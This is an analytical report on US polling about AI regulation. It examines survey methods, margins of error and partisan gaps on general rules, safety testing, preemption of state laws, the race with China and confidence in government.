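# Is US Public Opinion on AI Regulation Partisan? What the Polls Show

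## What would make opinion on AI regulation partisan, and how can a poll show it?

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether the government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and in most of these polls majorities of both Democrats and Republicans have said it should. For example, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October survey by a progressive polling project, found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Yet federal AI policy changed sharply when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025.

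### Three meanings of "partisan"

People use "partisan" in at least three senses. The first is opposed majorities, where most Democrats take one side of a question and most Republicans take the other. The second is a large party gap, meaning a large difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. The third is that supporters change their views when the party in power changes, perhaps because they follow a party cue, a signal of where their party or its leader stands.

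A poll can show one of these without the others. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favour a rule. The gap is 40 points, but majorities of both parties favour it. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the majorities are on opposite sides, but the gap is only 4 points. Or suppose each party's support for the rule is 70% when the other party holds the presidency and 50% when its own does. Pooling one poll taken under each party's president would show 60% support in both parties and no sign of partisanship.

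Real surveys also mix the types. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) that six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. In the same poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said rules should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

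A single poll can show opposed majorities and party gaps if its sample is large enough. Measuring change over time requires asking comparable samples the same question under presidents of both parties. Even then, the answers need careful interpretation, because a Democrat who was content with one administration's AI rules may ask for "more regulation" after the next administration removes them, without having changed her mind about what the rules should be.

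### How the pollsters find people

Pollsters differ most in how they recruit people for their samples. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has recruited its American Trends Panel by post since 2018. It draws households at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, so people cannot volunteer. It mails each household a letter and an incentive, and selects the adult with the next birthday.

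However, people selected at random do not have to reply. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), for a survey in June of that year, reports that 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the members sampled completed the June questionnaire. Multiplying the four figures gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew's claim to represent the country therefore depends on both random selection and statistical correction afterwards.

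The Gallup Panel also takes no volunteers. Gallup recruits its roughly 100,000 members by dialling telephone numbers at random or by sampling addresses.

YouGov runs an opt-in panel, which any adult living in the United States may join. YouGov's *Methodology* explains that the company chooses whom to invite to each survey so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, race, education and voting behaviour. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, documents a technique called matching that YouGov uses for some surveys. YouGov first draws a random "target sample" from the population and then, for each person in it, picks one or more volunteers who look similar in consumer and voter databases. Matching works to the extent that the volunteers think like the people they replace. They may not on AI, because people who sign up for online surveys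 may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education.

Gallup, which uses opt-in samples for some of its own work, says random samples have consistently proved more accurate. It reports that opt-in respondents are more likely to say "yes", to agree with statements and to rush. Bots are also a growing problem. If opt-in respondents in both parties agree too readily, a poll will exaggerate support for AI rules in both parties, and a bipartisan majority may partly reflect that habit. A forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick between two stated positions, removes the option of simply saying "yes", but the result then depends on how the pollster describes each position.

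Most of the policy questions from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) take that form. AIPI, a non-profit that favours caution on AI, began with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead used opt-in web panels from Cint Exchange to survey 1,007 likely voters. AIPI defends its panels by citing a 2023 exercise in which YouGov put some of the same questions to the same kind of voters and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the exercise could not reveal an error that volunteers in general share.

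In a funding appeal, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes its mission as channelling "public concern into effective governance". It says there that much of its attention is on the risk that humanity loses control of AI, and it lists polls among the ways it shows elected officials what voters want. Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group, according to AIPI's website. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled surveys on AI, calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

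The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), an advocacy think tank, has campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Its *Poll*, on a November 2025 attempt to add preemption to a military spending bill, came from a survey with YouGov. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) acknowledged the institute's position and said they had worded their questions as neutrally as they could. Their survey of almost 6,200 people used a different company from the institute's September 2025 poll, so a change between the two results could reflect a change of sample.

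A poll sponsor's aims influence which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though they don't make its figures wrong. Readers can check for this influence only if the sponsor publishes the full question wording, as AIPI does.

### Who counts as a Republican

Many Americans decline to pick a party when a pollster first asks. In 2025 a record 45% told Gallup that they were independents. According to FOX LA's *More Americans identify as political independents than ever, poll finds* (2026), 20% of adults were independents who leaned towards the Democrats, 15% leaned towards the Republicans and only 10% leaned neither way. Pollsters call those who lean towards a party leaners, and many, including Pew, count them with that party.

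Counting leaners as partisans changes what "independent" means. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also counts them this way, which left 115 independents among the 1,330 respondents to its early 2026 survey of AI opinion, under a tenth. Toscano and Stone's main comparison uses 2024 vote and ideology instead of party. Their "Republican-aligned" voters are people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, plus conservatives who did not vote. A gap between Trump and Harris voters is not quite the same as a gap between Republicans and Democrats, so a difference between two polls that define the groups differently may not be a trend.

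Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Pew Research Center says all good polling relies on this adjustment. In the first wave of the Annenberg panel, for example, college graduates made up 52% of respondents but only 36% of adult citizens, and weighting brought their share of the sample down to 38% (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024, *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*).

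Pew also weights by party affiliation and 2024 vote, and AIPI weights by 2024 vote. Gallup's standard weighting for its panel uses neither, although Gallup may add other adjustments for a particular study. Weighting by party keeps a sample with too many Democrats from distorting the national total. It does much less to make the party gap accurate, because that depends on whether the Republicans and Democrats who took the survey are typical of others in their party.

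### Why party figures are less certain

A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error. If a pollster repeated the survey 100 times with the same method, about 95 of the results would fall within that margin of the true figure. The margin is less reliable for an opt-in panel because nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, and Gallup warns that such samples violate the assumptions behind the usual formula.

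Even for a random sample, the published margin of error applies only to the whole sample. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews, so a group half the size has a margin about 1.4 times as wide. Marquette Law School Poll's *Methodology Statement* (2026) reports a margin of 3.2 points for all 1,076 adults in a survey, 4.9 for the 451 Republicans and the 452 Democrats, and 7.9 for the 172 independents.

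Larger surveys have smaller margins of error. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of 1.8 points overall, 2.8 for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, with leaners included in each party. An earlier survey, in February 2026, had 5,119 respondents and an overall margin of 1.6 points (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*).

AIPI's poll included only about 339 Republicans. Scaling up its overall margin of error of 4.2 points gives a margin of roughly 7 points for that group. AIPI calls partisan differences negligible on its main safety questions, where the parties differ by two to six points. A sample of that size can rule out a very large gap between the parties, but it cannot reliably distinguish a two-point gap from an eight-point one.

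The difference between two poll results has a larger margin of error than either result alone. In Pew Research Center's example, a group of about 160 people has a margin of 8 points on one candidate's support and 16 points on the difference between two candidates. The margin doubles because the same people are choosing between the two, so overestimating one candidate's support tends to mean underestimating the other's. Democrats and Republicans are separate groups, so their errors are as likely to offset each other as to add up. The margin for a party gap is therefore the square root of the sum of the two parties' squared margins.

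### The Annenberg question, worked through

Annenberg's survey, which ran from February 17 to March 20, 2026, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65% of all respondents answered "too little", as did 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points for the full sample and larger for subgroups, but the release does not give the subgroup figures.

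The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 646 Democrats, 519 Republicans and 115 independents. That makes 1,280, so 50 of the 1,330 respondents appear under no party.

The first step is to find what weighting costs. With 1,330 people and no weights, the margin around a figure of 50% would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,330) = 2.7 points

The 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. Annenberg's actual margin of 3.5 is 1.3 times as wide. That agrees with the survey's "design effect" of 1.68, a measure of the precision lost when some people count for more than others: the square root of 1.68 is 1.3. Put differently, the 1,330 weighted interviews carry about as much information as 790 unweighted ones. Applying the same factor to each party gives:

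- Republicans: 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 519) = 4.3, and 4.3 × 1.3 = 5.6 points
- Democrats: 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 646) = 3.2, and 3.2 × 1.3 = 4.2 points
- Party gap: √(5.6² + 4.2²) = 7.0 points

| | Interviews | "Too little" | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 646 | 77% | ±4.2 | 73% to 81% |
| Republicans | 519 | 53% | ±5.6 | 47% to 59% |
| Party gap | – | 24 points | ±7.0 | 17 to 31 points |

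Even at the low end of its range, the party gap is 17 points, with more Democrats than Republicans saying that the government has done too little.

The Annenberg poll does not clearly show a Republican majority. Its release reports majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, which is true of the people interviewed, but the share among all Republicans could easily be a little under half. If it were exactly half, a sample like this one would still produce 53% or more about one time in seven. Even without the adjustment for weighting, the margin of 4.3 points reaches below 50%. A poll would need about 1,800 Republicans, with the same loss from weighting, for a figure of 53% to be clearly above half. Pew's June survey, with its margin of 2.8 points for Republicans, was just about precise enough.

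"Too little" was still clearly the most common Republican answer. It led "about the right amount", which 39% of Republicans chose, by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points on that lead. Only 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said "too much". The parties therefore differ mainly in how many people want more regulation and how many are content with the current amount.

One survey cannot show how much of the gap depends on which party is in power. Annenberg asked its question while a Republican was president, and "the government has done too little" is partly a judgment of that administration. The parties were much further apart, by 65 points, on whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. Some Democrats who answered "too little" may have been judging Trump as much as the rules, and some satisfied Republicans may have been supporting him. Separating views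 of the rules from views of the president would require asking the same question under a Democratic president.

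## Do Republicans and Democrats want different AI rules?

Republicans and Democrats agree on general AI rules and on safety testing (checking an AI model for dangerous abilities or faults, usually before release), and the party gap on both is usually under 15 points. Republicans are more divided on preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. More of them oppose than support a plain ban on state AI laws, but many are unsure, and describing the policy differently can reverse the result.

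### General rules

In July 2023, Pew asked the 3,813 people in its survey who had heard of ChatGPT whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots' use or that it would not go far enough. Pew Research Center (2023) reports that 67% chose "not far enough" and 31% "too far". According to Governing (2023), a magazine about state and local government, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats were more concerned that regulation would go too far, which leaves about six in ten Republicans more concerned that it would not go far enough.

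In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults a similar question about AI in general for *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. These figures are lower than in 2023, but they don't show that support fell, because the 2024 sample included people who had never heard of ChatGPT and 16% of it was unsure, while only 2% gave no answer in 2023.

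YouGov (2023) polled 1,500 adult citizens with *The Economist* that May, and 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI "somewhat" or "heavily". Choosing "somewhat" doesn't commit respondents to much regulation, but YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) included a stronger option. In that August survey, 1,108 adult citizens each rated 21 of 42 industries. Half of those who rated AI wanted it "much more regulated", and another 21% wanted somewhat more regulation. The share choosing "much more regulated" was 44% for pornography and 43% for firearms.

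Some pollsters mention that rules could slow AI development. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind, and "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62% of voters, including most Republicans, chose "strict rules" that might slow innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules.

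Republicans still generally dislike regulation, but most worry that the government will regulate AI too little. On November 24 and 25, 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more about too much regulation or too little, both for AI and for business in general. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), 62% of Republicans worried that the government would not regulate AI enough, and 61% worried that it would regulate business too much. The share worried about too little regulation differed between the parties by 9 points for AI and 40 points for business.

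| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2023 | Regulate AI somewhat or heavily | 79% | 73% | 6 |
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | Regulation will not go far enough | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| Vigers and Lall, April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Government will not regulate AI enough | 71% | 62% | 9 |
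| Balara, May 2026 | Put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |

The similar gaps across these polls are evidence that advocacy groups aren't manufacturing the agreement. Pew takes no side on AI policy. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the Fox News poll together, using a random sample from a national voter file.

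The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point gap, which is the clear exception. The five questions in the table have no equivalent to Annenberg's answer option "about the right amount", so a Republican who is content with current policy may be counted as a supporter of regulation.

Republicans have not always made an exception for AI, either. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* cites 2022 Pew data in which 59% of Republicans thought the government would go too far in regulating driverless cars, while 69% of Democrats thought it would not go far enough. Those figures predate the spread of chatbots, so they may reflect when the data were collected as much as the subject of driverless cars.

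### Safety testing

In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters to choose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would mostly rely on companies to test their own models. Under "safety review", it would formally review the most advanced models before wide release, much as it reviews new drugs. According to AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose safety review.

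AIPI tried eight framings of federal oversight in that survey, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The 78% came from the question most favorable to oversight, which let respondents either require companies to build in protections against bioweapons and loss of human control or choose "no regulation", with users alone responsible for illegal acts. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to the one policymakers face, and on that question 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans wanted review to be required.

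In the AI Policy Institute's study, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems when they had to choose between that and no regulation. This 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error on a party gap in this sample is about 10 points. The institute writes that the widest partisan gap was 11 points, on export controls, but its own crosstabs show the 17-point gap and a 12-point gap on drug-style review.

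Which party supports oversight more also depends on the question. In all five forced-choice questions, Democrats backed oversight more than Republicans did, by 5 to 12 points. Three other questions each asked about a single proposal. Equal shares of Republicans and Democrats (72%) supported a testing bill in Congress. More Republicans than Democrats supported a formal review that "some White House officials" were considering (66% to 64%) and tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies (65% to 56%).

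One likely reason is that Republicans support oversight more, and Democrats less, when the Trump administration would be in charge. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. But the single-proposal questions also included a warning about government control or influence, which most of the forced choices lacked. AIPI did not vary the warning and the administration's role separately, so its data cannot show which one mattered. The eight framings are also not independent tests, because the same people answered all of them in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent.

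The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) asked about the White House's plan to test AI for safety in a May 7 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported the plan. When IFS asked about testing for national security and family well-being without presenting it as a White House policy, the two groups supported it equally.

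Only 4% of voters in the IFS poll opposed the plan, compared with 19% in AIPI's. AIPI told its respondents that critics feared red tape, slower innovation and too much government control. Hearing these objections probably explains some of the difference, though the samples differ too.

More Americans support testing AI systems than support having the government do it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% named the government and 37% named the companies themselves.

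### What happens when people hear both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation goes much further than AIPI in presenting objections. It briefs respondents, shows them arguments for and against a proposal, and then asks for a decision. Experts from each side review the material, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7. Its main AI proposal would require new programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, to pass a test before general use. The government or an approved third party would run the test. Respondents first rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans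 and 81% of Democrats favoured it.

Majorities of both parties found every opposing argument at least somewhat convincing. The most effective was that federal bureaucrats could build their own political bias into the tests, which 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found convincing. The supporting arguments did better, with at least 77% of each party finding each one convincing. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, told the University of Maryland (2025) that people are wary of regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

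Maryland's briefing may have raised support for the proposal a little. It describes AI's benefits first, but then lists harms that AI programs have already caused and compares the tests to those for new drugs. The final question also offered only "favor" and "oppose", and almost everyone picked one. In AIPI's survey, 15% to 18% of respondents were unsure about each of the three single proposals. Without them, support rises to 85% for the testing bill, 77% for the White House review and 72% for the existing tests, compared with 79% of all adults in the Maryland survey. AIPI, an advocacy group that wants more caution, and Maryland, a university that takes no position, therefore got similar results, although AIPI asked about the most advanced models and Maryland about decision-making software.

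The Maryland researchers have also repeated the question. Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered 3,610 registered voters that February, found 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans in favour. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which covered 2,509 adults in February 2026, found 82% and 78%. Support was therefore 12 points higher among Democrats in 2024 under Biden, 3 points higher among Republicans in 2025, and 4 points higher among Democrats in 2026 under Trump. Support for making companies tell the government how they trained their models shifted in the same direction, from 14 points higher among Democrats in 2024 to 1 point higher among Republicans in 2025. These shifts would fit a pattern in which people prefer tests run by their own party's administration, but the 2024 survey used a different panel and included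 only registered voters.

Between May 27 and June 25, 2026, the programme asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts about the testing proposal. At least 65% of Democrats and at least 69% of Republicans favoured it in every state and district. The researchers chose the policies in this series because earlier surveys had found agreement on them, so the results don't measure how often the parties agree on AI policy as a whole.

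### Blocking state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that led a coalition against the moratorium, commissioned the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%.

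A leading question in the same survey asked voters whether they agreed that AI brings excitement and risks, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 78% of Republicans sided with the states. That was 28 points more than had opposed the provision itself.

On June 18, 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) used plainer language, asking 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (IFS, 2025) reports that 55% were opposed and 18% were in support, with Trump voters opposed by a margin of more than 20 points. In November, IFS asked about adding preemption to the annual defence bill. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*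 (IFS, 2025) reports that Trump voters opposed this by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, and Harris voters by 70% to 14%. IFS calls this bipartisan opposition, but fewer than half of Trump voters were opposed.

Demand Progress surveyed voters the same month and described preemption in several ways. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the share who sided with the states and the second is the share who favored blocking state laws. The IFS row compares Harris and Trump voters.

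| Poll | What the question described | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year block in the budget bill | – | 50–31 |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Block in the defence bill | 70–14 | 43–25 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Bill to stop states passing AI laws | 57–30 | 47–41 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Block in the defence bill, with each party's argument | 65–16 | 32–44 |
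| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal minimum, or a single national standard | 61–24 | 38–46 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal standard with transparency rules | 64–22 | 44–40 |

Naming the parties greatly widened the gap between them. The gap in support for the states' side was 10 points before Demand Progress mentioned the parties and 33 points when it presented the defence bill as a dispute between Republicans and Democrats. When the question was about tactics, majorities in the two parties took opposite sides, with 71% of Democrats wanting their party to refuse to support a defence bill that blocked state AI laws and 60% of Republicans saying Democrats should pass it as written.

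Supporters of preemption usually describe it as replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national standard. That description seems to help them with Republicans, who in a Demand Progress poll preferred a "single national standard" by 8 points over a federal minimum that states could add to. Demand Progress opposes preemption, so it had no obvious reason to seek this result. But the lead is uncertain, because only 1,529 people answered the question, and if a third were Republicans, the margin of error on the lead would be about 9 points. Respondents had also just answered three questions that set the parties against each other over preemption, which may have pushed Republicans towards their party's position.

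Common Sense Media, IFS and Demand Progress, which wrote all the questions in the table, opposed preemption. Voters are divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

In June 2026, AIPI asked voters about a compromise that would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. It was the most popular option in both parties, chosen by 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Another 19% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would let states set their own rules, while 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. AIPI combines support for the compromise and for state rules to conclude that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority. But "until Congress passes federal legislation" could also mean that federal law should then replace state laws. On that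 reading, 66% of voters would accept preemption, either immediately or once a federal law exists.

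## Where does party loyalty change the answers?

Party loyalty changes Americans' answers about AI most when they judge the president or the government he runs, and much less when they choose between rules. The race with China is an exception. Republicans and Democrats differ on it even when a question mentions no politician.

### Confidence in the government

Party loyalty changes answers most clearly on confidence in the government to regulate AI, which Pew has asked about under presidents of both parties. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The 16-point gap had become a 13-point gap in the opposite direction, a reversal too large for sampling error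 to explain. The figure for all adults rose only from 62% to 67%, because the two parties' changes partly cancelled out.

Democrats had a reason besides party loyalty to lose confidence, because the Trump administration reversed earlier federal oversight of AI. The change in policy explains the Republican shift less well. Most Republicans worried that regulation would not go far enough, yet they became more confident as the government did less. Some may think light rules are more effective, but a simpler explanation is that they trust Trump more than they trusted Biden.

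Fox News polls may show a similar pattern. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports overall confidence in federal regulation of AI of 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, which looks like no change. But in the January poll, Fox News found majority confidence mainly among groups that don't usually put much faith in federal regulators: supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%).

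Early in Trump's second term, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to do this. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the EU. More Democrats therefore trusted the EU than trusted their own country. Majorities of both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

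A party gap also opened in views of AI companies, even though elections don't change who runs them. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found that this was true of 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. One possible reason is that people have come to associate the industry with Trump. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, whose products Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using, had a gap of only 1 point. That fits the explanation, but Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so we can't tell whether its gap changed.

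### Concern about AI itself

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%, while concern among Republicans had fallen from 59% in 2023.

The dates are only partly consistent with these trends being another effect of Trump's return. Three-quarters of the rise among Democrats had happened by 2023, while Biden was president. The fall among Republicans spans the change of president, but many more people also began using chatbots during those two years.

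Polls from 2026 differ on how far apart the parties are on AI. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In April, Fox News had found a wider split, with 53% of Republicans holding a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats an unfavourable one (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

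The answer options explain some of this. About a third of each party told Annenberg that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, while almost everyone in the Fox poll took a side. Independents in the Fox poll were at least as negative as Democrats, at 64% unfavourable, so Republicans stand out. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats did, but only a minority in each party trusted it.

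### The race with China

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Another 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats called it unimportant. Democrats were also more likely to think that China was already ahead (43% to 30%), so confidence in a US lead doesn't explain why they care less about it.

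Answers differed even more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% considered leadership important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans are older on average, so some of the 20-point party gap probably reflects age.

People can want the US to lead in AI and still want safety rules. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (Politico, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Politico also asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who did not identify with MAGA, 54% chose safety, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%.

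Partisan differences can depend on how a pollster describes the drawbacks of caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of every group, but the question did not mention that caution might mean losing the lead. Change Research included that possibility in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 voters about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still chose the rules and that, despite a clear party difference, more Republicans were in favour than against.

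In September, after AI insiders had publicly warned of disaster, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split over whether to accept a slowdown if the US might fall behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Republicans who oppose a slowdown may therefore accept that AI is dangerous but think that losing to China is worse.

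### Which party do voters prefer on AI?

Voters have not settled on either party as the better one on AI, and the polls do not agree on which is ahead.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, mid-September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% |

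The Washington Times (2026) reports that 33% of voters in NBC's March poll thought neither party was good on AI and another 24% saw little difference. Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, and 13% of Republicans picked the Democrats. Many of those choices were probably weak preferences that NBC's respondents could avoid expressing.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September the New York Times/Siena poll found Republicans leading on AI and no other issue, though the lead was within the margin of error. Within two weeks, two other pollsters had Democrats ahead on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described their advantage as "significant", and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put it at 13 points. The pollsters asked different questions, so the sequence is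 poor evidence that voters moved. Quinnipiac's comparison across issues is more informative. On AI, 29% named neither party, compared with 9% on immigration.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

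### Do voters adopt their leaders' positions?

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller offered an account of how an issue like AI regulation can become partisan. He argued that most people don't have fixed opinions on policy. The more closely they follow politics, the more messages they hear from politicians and the media, and they accept the ones that suit their political leanings. They then answer poll questions based on whatever comes to mind. When leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters in both parties move together, but when leaders disagree, these voters move furthest apart because they know their side's position.

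Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. When people learned a candidate's position, they mostly kept their candidate and changed their own views to match, instead of changing their vote. Lenz also found that voters do judge leaders on performance, such as the state of the economy.

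The theory predicts small party gaps on AI while leaders are silent or divided, and larger ones once each party has a clear position. Consistent with this, *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators and AI policy, found broad bipartisan support early on, when the issue had no established party cues. Those cues are still unclear. Trump has pushed for rapid development, but his White House also planned safety tests, and Florida's Republican governor opposes his efforts to override state laws. Democrats lack a common plan.

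The even split among MAGA voters on China also fits this explanation, since they are the voters most likely to follow Trump. It isn't proof, because people who already cared about beating China may have been drawn to MAGA.

Annenberg's polls show no sign that Republicans are adopting Trump's preference for light regulation, which should lower the share who say that the government has done too little. Between early spring and summer 2026, that share rose 5 points to 58% among Republicans and 3 points to 80% among Democrats, though both changes are within sampling error. Trump voters in Republican states also say they would oppose Republican candidates who push to accelerate AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Lenz's findings are a reason to doubt that they would, since voters who learn that their own candidate favours acceleration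 may change their minds about AI instead.

An experiment could largely settle whether party loyalty changes people's answers. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to everyone, tell a random half that Trump supports it, and compare the two groups' answers. No published study appears to have done this using Trump's name or a party's.

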